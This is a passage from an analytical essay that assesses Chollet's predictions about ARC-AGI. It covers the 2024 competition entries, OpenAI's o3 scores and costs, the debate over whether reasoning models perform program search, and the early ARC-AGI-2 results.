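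MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, whose work Chollet had discussed with Patel, got the top score on the private set, 55.5%. The team was ineligible for a prize because it declined to publish its code during the competition. Its later paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), reports that answering several transformed copies of a puzzle and voting on the answers multiplied private-set accuracy by 2.6, and that test-time fine-tuning then tripled it.

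A team called the ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. In *The LLM ARChitect*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann describe a system that also predicts grids directly. It cuts the model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each cell is exactly one token, and fine-tunes on the hidden puzzles' examples. It then searches over finished grids rather than programs. The model fills in the output cell by cell, and the search follows every continuation whose accumulated probability stays above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 9%, at most 11 complete grids can survive for any one version of a puzzle, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Finally, the model scores each candidate under several rotations and recolourings, and the system multiplies the probabilities, because a wrong answer seldom looks plausible in every version.

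Franzen and colleagues (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, measured what each part of a later version added on the public set:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 18.3% |
| Adding test-time training | 44.5% |
| Adding 16 transformed copies of each puzzle | 62.5% |
| Adding the combined scoring | 67.6% |
| Adding the search over grids | 71.6% |

The search over grids added four points, and test-time training added 26. The system evaluated about nine candidates per puzzle, compared with thousands for Greenblatt's, and cost about two cents per puzzle.

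Some of the 2024 entries came close to the mass training on generated puzzles that Chollet had ruled out. But the ARChitects' winning run used only existing puzzles and generated variations on them, with no newly invented ones. A late run that added 200,000 synthetic puzzles scored 56.5%, three points more than the winning run, so training on invented puzzles doesn't explain most of the result.

### Writing the program or predicting the answer

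Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues at Cornell made the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They trained models with the same architecture on the same puzzles, some to write a Python program for the rule and others to predict the output grid. On the public set, program writing solved 38% and direct prediction 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%. Program writing did better on puzzles that required exact computation or combined several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier, more perceptual rules.

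Test-time training weakened the case that some puzzles need an explicit program. The Cornell team's direct predictor had solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program writer could solve. After Akyürek and colleagues applied test-time training to it, it solved 73.5% of them. Most of the puzzles that had seemed to favour writing a program did not require one. Combining program writing with direct prediction still helped, raising the public score from 53.0% to 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. A joint entry from the two teams scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

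| System | Method | Hidden-set score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Kaggle winner | Search over hand-written operations | 20% (private) |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o writes programs | 43% (semi-private) |
| Akyürek, Li and colleagues | Test-time training and program writing | 47.5% (semi-private) |
| ARChitects | Test-time training and direct prediction | 53.5% (private) |
| Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and revises programs | 53.6% (semi-private) |
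| MindsAI | Test-time training and direct prediction | 55.5% (private) |

The sets and computing budgets differ, so a gap of a few points in this table means little. Greenblatt's and Berman's results support the architecture claim in that a neural network did far better with a program search than it had alone. But the claim is that success requires such a search, and the ARChitects scored about as well as Berman without having a model write any programs.

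The ARChitects' system counts as program search only under the broad claim, if at all. Chollet had already called Cole's fine-tuning a form of program synthesis, and a defender could say the same of this system. But gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights, while program search tries alternatives and tests each one. Nobody can read the rule the network learns, and the network may fail to reproduce even the examples it trained on. The system also lacks the library of reusable abstractions in Chollet's proposed design.

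Chollet's second prediction, about architecture, was wrong for the 2024 competition, because both leading Kaggle teams relied on test-time training and direct prediction. The pattern continued in 2025, when the winner built on the ARChitects' system, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. His prediction held up better on the public leaderboard, where entrants could use commercial models and far more computing power. Berman's program search finished 2024 there ahead of the other competitors' entries.

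## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, 22 points more than Berman's program search. With much more computing power, it scored 87.5%. Six months earlier, Chollet had told Patel that a language model would fail on puzzles like these. He now called o3 "a genuine breakthrough", though he also thought the result showed he had been right about scaling.

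### The test and its cost

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings, in which the model made either 6 or 1,024 separate attempts at each task. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote about the result the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. As she understood the procedure, o3's final answer was the grid it produced most often.

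| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about $22 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

These costs use the price ARC Prize adopted in December 2025, $80 per million tokens, which is the price of a later model, o3-pro. ARC Prize still lists $167 per task for the third row, but that figure seems to be based on an older price, so the table gives the cost of 111 million tokens at the new price.

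ARC Prize has twice revised its estimates of what the o3 runs cost. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives the original figures for the semi-private set as $20 and $3,460 per task. In March 2025 ARC Prize began using o1-pro's prices, which raised the higher figure to about $30,000 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*). Only the assumed price per token changed, and OpenAI has not said what the runs cost it. Even the lowest estimate for six attempts was four times the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

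On the semi-private set, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both compute settings, but the higher setting made more attempts. It used 57 million tokens per puzzle, or roughly 43 million words. Making 171 times as many attempts added 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling, which is about half the gain per doubling that Greenblatt got from GPT-4o. Greenblatt's system could check its programs against the examples, but a vote among o3's attempts provides no such check.

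Pfister and Jud argued that o3 had succeeded by trying vast numbers of combinations of known operations. ARC allows this, but most problems in the physical world don't, because a solver can't test its answers in advance. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, finds out only after spoiling the drink. The criticism of ARC is fair, but the explanation of o3 fits the 1,024-attempt run better than the six-attempt run, which already scored 75.7%. A single long attempt might contain many trials, but Pfister and Jud had no direct evidence of this and relied on Chollet's guess about how o3 worked.

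### Practice on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so the training's effect on the score is unknown.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thought OpenAI's announcement had misled people. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he complained that an average viewer would have thought o3 took the test without prior training on it, as a person would. He added that Chollet had publicly agreed it would have been best to show results for a model without the ARC training. Marcus also objected that the charts left out rival results, including the MIT work on test-time training, and so exaggerated o3's lead. ARC Prize's own post on o3 lends some support to this objection, since it mentioned that a large ensemble of Kaggle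 entries could score 81% on the private set.

Still, training on 300 puzzles probably doesn't explain most of o3's score. OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further fine-tuning for ARC. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ARC-style puzzles, and it scored only 18.3% on the public set before they added test-time training, though it was much smaller than o3.

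In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model under the name o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores:

| Released o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |

At medium effort, the model returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong. At high effort, it answered only 37 and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because it covered too few tasks. The 82% probably also overstates the model's accuracy, since the tasks it finished first tended to be easier. On the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the differences between settings mean little, since the paper *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as probable noise. By June, ARC Prize had a high-effort score of 6.5% on that benchmark, while o3-pro scored 4.9% at nine times the cost per task.

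OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC, although the model had probably come across some of the public puzzles. It scored 53%, down from 75.7% for the earlier version, which had been trained on ARC. The drop can't be attributed to the training difference alone, because OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, added image input, tuned it for chat and reduced the computing power available for each answer. The result does show that a model with no deliberate ARC training could score ten times GPT-4o's 5%.

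### The puzzles o3 got wrong

o3 failed 34 of the 400 public tasks even with 1,024 attempts at each. ARC Prize released the data and asked outsiders to help explain the failures, which it called "straightforward for humans". One published example has single blue squares and some rectangles. The solver has to draw a line between the blue squares and, if the line crosses a rectangle, turn that rectangle blue.

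People find many ARC puzzles hard. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of 1,729 online workers, the average score on the public evaluation tasks was 64.2% with three tries, although 98.8% of the study's tasks were solved by at least one person. So o3 did much better than the average worker, but it failed some puzzles that look easy.

Grid size accounts for part of this. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, who writes as anokas, sorted the tasks by the number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. With o3, the limit rose to perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that starts to handle that size will score much higher even if its reasoning has improved only slightly. People's success did not depend on size. o3 did better than the average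 person on small grids and worse on the largest. In several cases o3 seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

Bober-Irizar had no access to o3, so he tested the idea on o1-mini. He took 39 puzzles that the model had solved and duplicated every row and column, which quadruples the number of cells but leaves the rule much the same. The model solved only eight of the enlarged versions. Luck explains some of the drop, because o1-mini doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. Of the 57 it had solved for ARC Prize, it solved 39 when Bober-Irizar tried them again. At that rate it would have failed about 12 of the 39 even at their original size, but it failed 31 of the enlarged versions. If larger grids also make puzzles harder for other models, ARC understated how well the older ones could reason and overstated how much o3 had improved on them.

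Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, pooled 16 other models and methods, which together solved nine of the 34 puzzles that o3 could not. This is a best-case count, since it credits the pool whenever any member is right. But the pool solved only 69.5% of the public tasks, far fewer than o3, so o3's failures on those nine puzzles probably reflect its particular weaknesses more than any general limit on language models.

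### Whether o3 found the intended rules

Mitchell was impressed by the score, but she noted that o3 had relied on training on ARC and enormous computing power, while the original benchmark was meant to require little of either. She also asked whether o3 was using abstractions that would carry over to variations on the same puzzles. A model can produce the right grid using a rule that happens to work only for that puzzle.

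She and her colleagues later examined this in the released o3, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid. At medium effort, with the grids given as text, o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people. The researchers then judged the rules from a run in which o3 could also use Python. About 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or was not the one the designers intended, compared with about 7% for people. On one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but o3 proposed removing the smallest ones.

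The comparison is a little unfair to o3. People saw pictures while o3 received digits, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. An unintended rule can also be a reasonable inference from a few examples. Most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 images and let it use Python, its rule was the intended one on 40% of tasks, but its grid was correct on only 29.2%. This fits Bober-Irizar's view that much of the difficulty is in handling the grids.

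Newer models also find general rules without applying them reliably. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best model got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Yet tasks requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations inside the networks even when the full rules were quite different. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only match surface patterns.

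### Chollet before and after

| Subject | June 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New puzzles | A language model facing something truly novel "will fail" | "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" |
| Scale | A larger model would fail too | "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results" |
| AGI | A score of 80% within a year would "quite possibly" mean language models were on track | "I don't think o3 is AGI yet" |

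Chollet changed his mind about what AI systems could do on new puzzles, but not about scale. His remarks about AGI are consistent with each other, since a system can be on track for AGI without having reached it. He could have used his proviso about training to dismiss o3's score because of the 300 puzzles it had trained on, but to his credit he didn't. In January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but he said little about how much.

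Chollet's remark about GPT-4 is plausible, though nobody ran that exact experiment. Greenblatt's work, which raised GPT-4o from 5% to 43% on the semi-private set, comes closest. More computing power helped the older model a great deal but left it 33 points behind o3's score with six attempts. Chollet went further and wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", but it doesn't, because OpenAI had not disclosed o3's design and a new training method could have produced the gain without a change of architecture.

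### Scoring the result

The case against Chollet is that he had offered ARC as a test that pattern-retrieving models could not pass, and had agreed in advance that a high score would be significant. A system built on a language model then scored high on unpublished puzzles, using what Mitchell described as a very simple prompt. If o3 counts as a language model, as most people would say it does, then his forecast about whether one would score 80% by June 2025 was wrong, though o3 needed 1,024 attempts per puzzle to pass that mark. He could still defend the forecast by arguing that reasoning models are a different kind of system, but that defense depends on how o3 works.

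His defenders can reply that o3 is the best evidence yet for his claim about scaling. Years of building larger models had barely raised the score, and a new way of training and running the models then raised it to 75.7%. Bober-Irizar's findings weaken this argument somewhat, because GPT-4o may have failed many puzzles by misreading the grids. o3's base model may also have had better pretraining than GPT-4o, which outsiders can't check. But o3 reasoned at length before answering, so even a perfect score would not have shown that pretraining alone was enough. The result contradicts the claim that systems built on language models cannot adapt to new tasks, but it doesn't refute the claim about scaling.

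## Whether reasoning models are doing program search

When Chollet wrote up o3's ARC score in December 2024, he suggested that o3 had achieved it by assembling a new program for each puzzle, which he had said language models could not do. If he was right, the best ARC score yet had come from roughly the kind of system he recommended. But OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, and Chollet acknowledged that he could "only speculate" about the details.

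### Chollet's account

In his post for ARC Prize, Chollet starts from his older picture of a language model as a store of programs that a prompt can fetch. A system facing something new must also combine stored programs into one that nobody has stored. He thought o3 did this in four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought describing how to get from the puzzle's inputs to its outputs. This text is the program, written in plain language.
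2. The model searches among many possible chains, backtracking when one goes badly. Chollet compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that explores possible moves as a branching tree and spends most of its effort on the promising branches.
3. Some kind of evaluator model "presumably" judges which chains are promising.
4. The base language model supplies the prior, a sense of which steps are plausible, so that the search doesn't have to try everything.

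The language model then carries out the program by following its own instructions. For the earlier mirror-image puzzle, the program might be "flip each row from left to right, then turn the blue cells red". A Python interpreter applies such a rule the same way every time, but a language model may skip a row, as o3 sometimes seemed to do on large grids.

Chollet conceded that o3 lacked two features of the guided program search he had recommended: a way to check programs by running them, and the ability to teach itself, as AlphaZero had taught itself board games. These are the two handicaps in his fourth prediction. He still called the result a "clear confirmation" that guided search over programs is powerful.

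Being unable to run the program may matter less on ARC than elsewhere, because a model can check its rule in its chain of thought by applying it to a puzzle's solved examples and comparing the results with the right answers. This check is less reliable than running code.

### What the developers said

On the day of the announcement, Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) and that o3 came from scaling up the same training. Ben Dickson quoted the post in *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a VentureBeat article reposted on Kowatek. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* gives a similar account. McAleese was in a position to know, but the post described the model, so it doesn't rule out extra software that chose among the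 model's answers. ARC Prize's test required some way to choose, because o3 made at least six attempts at each puzzle.

Denny Zhou, who led reasoning research at Google DeepMind, called the combination of search and reinforcement learning a "dead end" the same day. Zhou was talking about how to build reasoning models and had no inside knowledge of o3. His lecture slides, *LLM Reasoning* (2025), illustrate the view with a problem he gave to Gemini 2.0: combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each once and only addition and multiplication, to make 2025. A conventional program would try enormous numbers of combinations. Gemini noticed that 2025 is 45 × 45 and aimed for two groups worth 45 each. Its answer was

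(10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1)

This equals 2025, but it leaves out the 6, despite the claim in Gemini's output that every number was used. Replacing the second group with 3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1 would have fixed the error. The example supports Chollet as well as Zhou. A good insight let Gemini avoid an exhaustive search, but Gemini then made a mistake that one line of code would have caught.

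Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI made the fullest case against search at test time in his newsletter Interconnects, in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He argued that the search happens during reinforcement learning, when the model tries many chains of reasoning. The trained model then writes a single chain, using habits it has learned, such as changing its approach when stuck. Many people took OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy rising with test-time computing power as a sign of search. Lambert pointed out that anyone could produce such a chart by sampling ordinary responses and grouping them by length. He had earlier believed that o1 did search at test time, with a verifier scoring each step. Later that month, in *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he wrote that there was "no evidence other than hearsay" that o3 had added tree search. He was also working from public information.

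Part of this disagreement is about the word "search", which can refer to at least three things:

- External search, in which separate software decides which partial solution the model should extend. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a well-known example, Tree of Thoughts. The model proposes next steps and an evaluator scores them. The software then either keeps a fixed number of the best at each stage or follows one line until its score drops too low.
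- Sampling and selection, in which the model writes many complete answers and a vote or a checker picks one.
- Exploration within a chain, in which the model tries an idea, rejects it and tries another in one continuous text. Researchers call this in-context search.

Chollet's comparison with AlphaZero implies external search, which Lambert doubted and Zhou disparaged. Nobody disputed that o3 had used sampling to reach its scores. Zhou's slides even recommend sampling many responses and taking the most common answer.

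### Counting o3's tokens

Chollet thought o3 used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle because it had to explore an enormous number of paths. ARC Prize published the totals, and dividing them by the number of puzzles and attempts gives the average length of an attempt:

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 55,800 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 55,700 |
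| Public | 6 | 46,300 |
| Public | 1,024 | 23,200 |

On the semi-private set, the tens of millions of tokens came from 1,024 attempts of ordinary length. Interconnects made much the same calculation and saw no need to assume that OpenAI had added a search. Each attempt was about two and a half times as long as the 22,000 tokens ARC Prize reported for o1 at high effort, so one long chain of thought could account for it.

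If the extra computing power had gone into a deeper tree, each attempt should have been longer, but attempts did not get longer on either set. The average length stayed the same on the semi-private set, which fits parallel attempts better. This is weak evidence, because a system could run a tree search of fixed size within each attempt, and the totals may leave out discarded branches. The public figures are also hard to explain. The average length halved on that set, which shouldn't happen when taking more samples from the same model on the same puzzles, so either the two runs differed in some other way or one of the totals is wrong.

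Most of o3's 1,024 attempts may also have used computing power without adding much accuracy, if o3 behaved like an example in a lecture by Noam Brown, who worked on search at OpenAI. Voting in that example stopped helping before 100 samples, according to Liu's notes, *RL for LLM Reasoning*. Samples from one model tend to share its mistakes.

### DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero, two reasoning models with downloadable weights and a published account of their training. Both write one chain of thought and then answer, with no search at run time. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares them with o1, which it also lists as using no search:

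| Model | Human-labelled reasoning in training | Tokens per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No | 11,000 | 14% |
| R1 | Yes | 6,000 | 15.8% |
| o1, low effort | Yes (presumed) | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, high effort | Yes (presumed) | 22,000 | 35% |

R1's score is poor evidence that a single chain is enough for ARC, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14% without reasoning at length. o1 is a better example if ARC Prize was right to classify it as using a single chain, because it scored 35%, seven times GPT-4o's score. But in September 2024 ARC Prize had speculated that o1 applied "search or backtracking" while answering. By January it had changed its mind about o1 but still listed o3 as searching, and it acknowledged that it had to speculate because of OpenAI's secrecy.

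R1-Zero matters more for Chollet's fourth prediction, which was partly that systems like o3 would depend on human-written reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on subjects such as mathematics and coding where software can check the answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 71%, compared with about 40% for the base model and 76% for R1, which was also trained on human-labelled examples. R1-Zero and R1 scored almost the same on ARC.

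This part of the prediction was wrong, as DeepSeek showed about a month later. Chollet had specified "expert-labeled" data, and R1-Zero used none, though its base model was pretrained on text containing plenty of human reasoning. ARC Prize accepted that models don't need human examples where answers are easy to verify, but thought they still needed them to reason well across many subjects.

A better objection is that R1-Zero scored only 14%, so o3 might still have relied on human examples. OpenAI's statement about o1, which Interconnects quoted before o3's announcement, suggests otherwise. The company said that training a model on its own chains worked "even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". Zhou likewise argues that models trained on human solutions generalise poorly and that more such data doesn't help much.

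### Inside a chain of thought

Exploration within a chain is the kind of search reasoning models are most likely to do, and it could be very valuable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would get all 20 right in 1.2% of attempts, so if it started over each time, it would need about 87 attempts, or 1,700 steps. A model that noticed each mistake at once and redid only that step would need 25 steps on average. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) similarly proves that a model's chance of success in one attempt can shrink exponentially as problems get longer while the number of sequential attempts it needs grows only polynomially, provided its reflections reliably identify early errors.

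Models do seem to consider alternatives. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three open models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. In many of the reasoning chains, the model was briefly confident of one or more answers that it later abandoned. In tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, these chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The discarded answers tended to recur when the model tried a problem again, so they were probably not random.

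The models were worse at checking themselves. Scalena and colleagues found that one sentence usually tipped the model towards its final answer, on average nearer the middle of the chain than the end. Later sentences often sounded like careful rechecking but rarely changed the answer. When they altered half the numbers before the tipping point, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 27% of the time, compared with 72% when they altered half the numbers after it. The later text still had some effect, since altering it changed the answer in the other 28% of cases.

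Similarly, *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reflection after a model's first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of its tokens and improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. These figures don't count ideas that a model dropped before reaching any answer, and more of the useful exploration may happen at that stage. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates that about 35% of the reasoning steps in Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, have almost no effect on its answer. Some apparent self-checks also have almost no effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that responses typically contain at least one consequential step, but that most contain none when the prompt includes a hint about the answer.

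*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the closest comparison with classical search. The researchers had models play four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board, then used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves each model had considered. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, while earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

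Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its tree. Using the tree worked better than ignoring it, so the written deliberation did carry information about the choice. But for every model, predictions improved when the researchers discarded everything beyond the first move. The models wrote out replies and counter-replies, but their choices mostly didn't reflect them. An AlphaZero-style tree search would have used the values of those later positions to evaluate the first move.

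Other researchers have also found the exploration disorderly. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports "semantic backtracking" in o1's trace on a mathematics problem, meaning that the trace repeatedly returns to the same points. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes models that repeat themselves, take invalid steps and do much worse as problems get more complex. Teaching a model to search properly does not easily fix this. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) warns that models trained on the written record of a systematic search through an arithmetic game may produce long but ineffective chains of reasoning.

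A model can also explore without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HUGINN, a small model that runs the same internal layers repeatedly before answering, switched from one favoured answer to another in 32% of cases, and that this backtracking improved its accuracy by 34%. Patel had asked Chollet whether a network's middle layers might be searching, and HUGINN is a modest example of something like that. It was choosing among answers supplied with the question, which is much easier than inventing a rule, but the result still counts against treating the written chain as the whole program.

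These studies used mathematics, logic and games, mostly with open models, because the leading companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning. They show models trying out answers and moves, but Chollet's account requires models to try out rules. The rules that Beger and colleagues collected from o3 don't establish whether it does this, because o3 stated them in its final answer and may have reasoned differently in its chain of thought. This could be tested directly by replacing the rule in an open model's chain of thought on an ARC puzzle and checking whether its output grid changes to match.

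### Which systems search

| System | External search | Sampling and selection | Exploration within a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Yes | No | No |
| ARChitects | Yes, over grids | Yes | No |
| Greenblatt's GPT-4o system | Partly, in choosing what to revise | Yes, by running code | Little |
| o3 (December 2024) | No good evidence | Yes | Probably |
| R1 and R1-Zero | No | No | Probably, though not systematically |

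Only Greenblatt's system meets the usual definition of program search, because it generates executable programs and tests them on the examples. o3's sampling resembles program search but lacks that test.

### Verdict on the missing check

The evidence mostly supports the other part of the fourth prediction, that judging plain-language programs "might go wrong" on unfamiliar problems. Gemini miscounted its own numbers, models seldom correct their answers when they recheck them, and in the study by Beger and colleagues, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule. But o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles without, as far as anyone knows, executing any code. This part of the prediction is too vague to score, because Chollet gave no error rate and almost any result is consistent with a claim that something might go wrong.

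### Prediction, explanation or redefinition

The best case for calling Chollet's account a prediction is what he and his colleagues wrote before o3. In June 2024 he forecast that progress would come from merging deep learning with program search. That September, in its post on o1, ARC Prize described chains of thought as programs that let a model combine pieces it had learned. But in the same post it expected systems like o1 to "struggle to crack problems that require synthesizing brand new reasoning on the fly". If McAleese was right that o3 was o1 with more reinforcement learning, ARC Prize had described such systems in the right terms but wrongly predicted what they could do. In December Chollet wrote that the "o series", which includes o1, had fixed the problem.

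The account is stronger as an explanation after the fact. Chollet labelled it as speculation, and it offered a reason why reasoning had raised scores when increasing model size had not. It also included details that others could check, but R1-Zero refuted the supposed need for human-written reasoning, and no good evidence has emerged for the tree search or the separate evaluator. The more general idea has held up better, since models can combine familiar steps into new solutions while working on a problem, and they sometimes try several answers before settling on one.

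The charge of redefinition is that "program" once meant code that a computer could run and test, and came to include a paragraph that a language model reads and follows. *ARC Prize 2025* still uses the term broadly, calling the refinement loop the main development of that year and defining it as a form of "program optimization". In Chollet's defence, he explained in the same post how o3 differed from his proposal, and he had already used "program synthesis" loosely in June to describe Jack Cole's fine-tuning.

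On balance, Chollet's account of o3 was a candid explanation after the fact. But he redefined program search when he counted o3 as confirmation of it. In June he had described a system whose outer structure was a search over discrete programs, and o3 reached the highest score of 2024 without any known structure of that kind. This result is evidence against his claim about architecture and confirms only the broad claim.

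## ARC-AGI-2: from a few per cent to over 85%

Three months after o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize launched a second version of the benchmark, on which almost every system scored close to zero. Chollet had forecast that o3 would do badly on it, and it did. But commercial models were scoring 85% by the spring of 2026, and by November the best had reached 95.8%. The main defence of the thesis is that these models had been trained on so many similar puzzles that nothing in the test was new to them any more.

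### What changed in the puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids, the handful of examples and the two guesses. To make brute force less useful, the designers dropped every puzzle that anyone had solved in the 2020 Kaggle competition, where most successful entries had relied on it. They also studied where reasoning models went wrong and wrote new puzzles to target those weaknesses. The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact.

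In one type of puzzle, the grid contains its own key. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives an example in which some coloured rectangles have holes in them, and the number of holes determines how to colour the other shapes. If the red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes must turn red. As a program:

```
key = {count_holes(r): colour(r) for r in key_rectangles(grid)}
for shape in other_shapes(grid):
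    recolour(shape, key[count_holes(shape)])
```

This is only three lines long, but it would be hard to find by searching through chains of fixed operations such as "mirror" and "crop", because the solver has to build a lookup table from the grid and then consult it for each shape. Reasoning models had a different problem with this puzzle, according to ARC Prize's launch post (2025). They checked for symmetry and tried mirror images, but did not treat the symbols as having meaning.

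Other puzzles require the solver to place objects one after another, with each position depending on the last. In others, the rule varies with context, so shapes stack on the left or right depending on the colour of an outline.

The 2020 winner's program scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the designers had removed puzzles that such programs could solve. Their removal less fully explains the drop for the ARChitects' 2024 system, which predicted grids directly and fell from 56.0% to 2.5%.

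### How well people do

The foundation tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. It discarded puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so every puzzle in the evaluation sets had been solved by at least two people. ARC Prize therefore gives the human score as 100%, although the average test-taker scored 60%. The later paper reports higher averages for the final puzzles, with 66% counting by test grid and 75% counting by puzzle.

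Chollet had forecast that a smart person would score over 95% without training. The study can't confirm this, because no participant took the whole test. Participants attempted an average of 33 test grids each, from a pool of 1,848. Some were much faster and more accurate than others, so a few might have scored very high on a full set. Chollet may also have been thinking of the two people who had scored over 95% on ARC-AGI-1. Still, the average of 60% suggests that his forecast was optimistic for anyone but an exceptional solver.

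The study did support the claim that the puzzles need no special knowledge. The researchers found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, programming experience or self-reported mathematical ability.

### Verdict on the o3 forecast

The third prediction was that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with a great deal of computing power. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored no more than 6.5% at any setting. ARC Prize reported at the time that, in the first high-effort test, it returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles and got 6% of those right, or about one puzzle.

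Chollet had been writing about an earlier version of o3, not the released model. The foundation had only partial results for that version, based on puzzles carried over from ARC-AGI-1. From these it estimated that the earlier version would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 with six attempts per puzzle, and perhaps 15% to 20% with thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle.

The prediction was right about o3, since every measured score and both estimates were well under 30%. But it was not a risky prediction, because Chollet had seen early results, was helping to design the test, and had left a wide margin by choosing 30%. It also covered only one model, on a benchmark designed partly to target the weaknesses of that generation, so its success is weak evidence about what later models could do. The prediction's claim about people remains unsupported.

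### Twenty months of commercial scores

The scores below are for commercial systems, which ARC Prize tests on the semi-private set.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Systems listed at launch | 0–4% | $0.08 to $200 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
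| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
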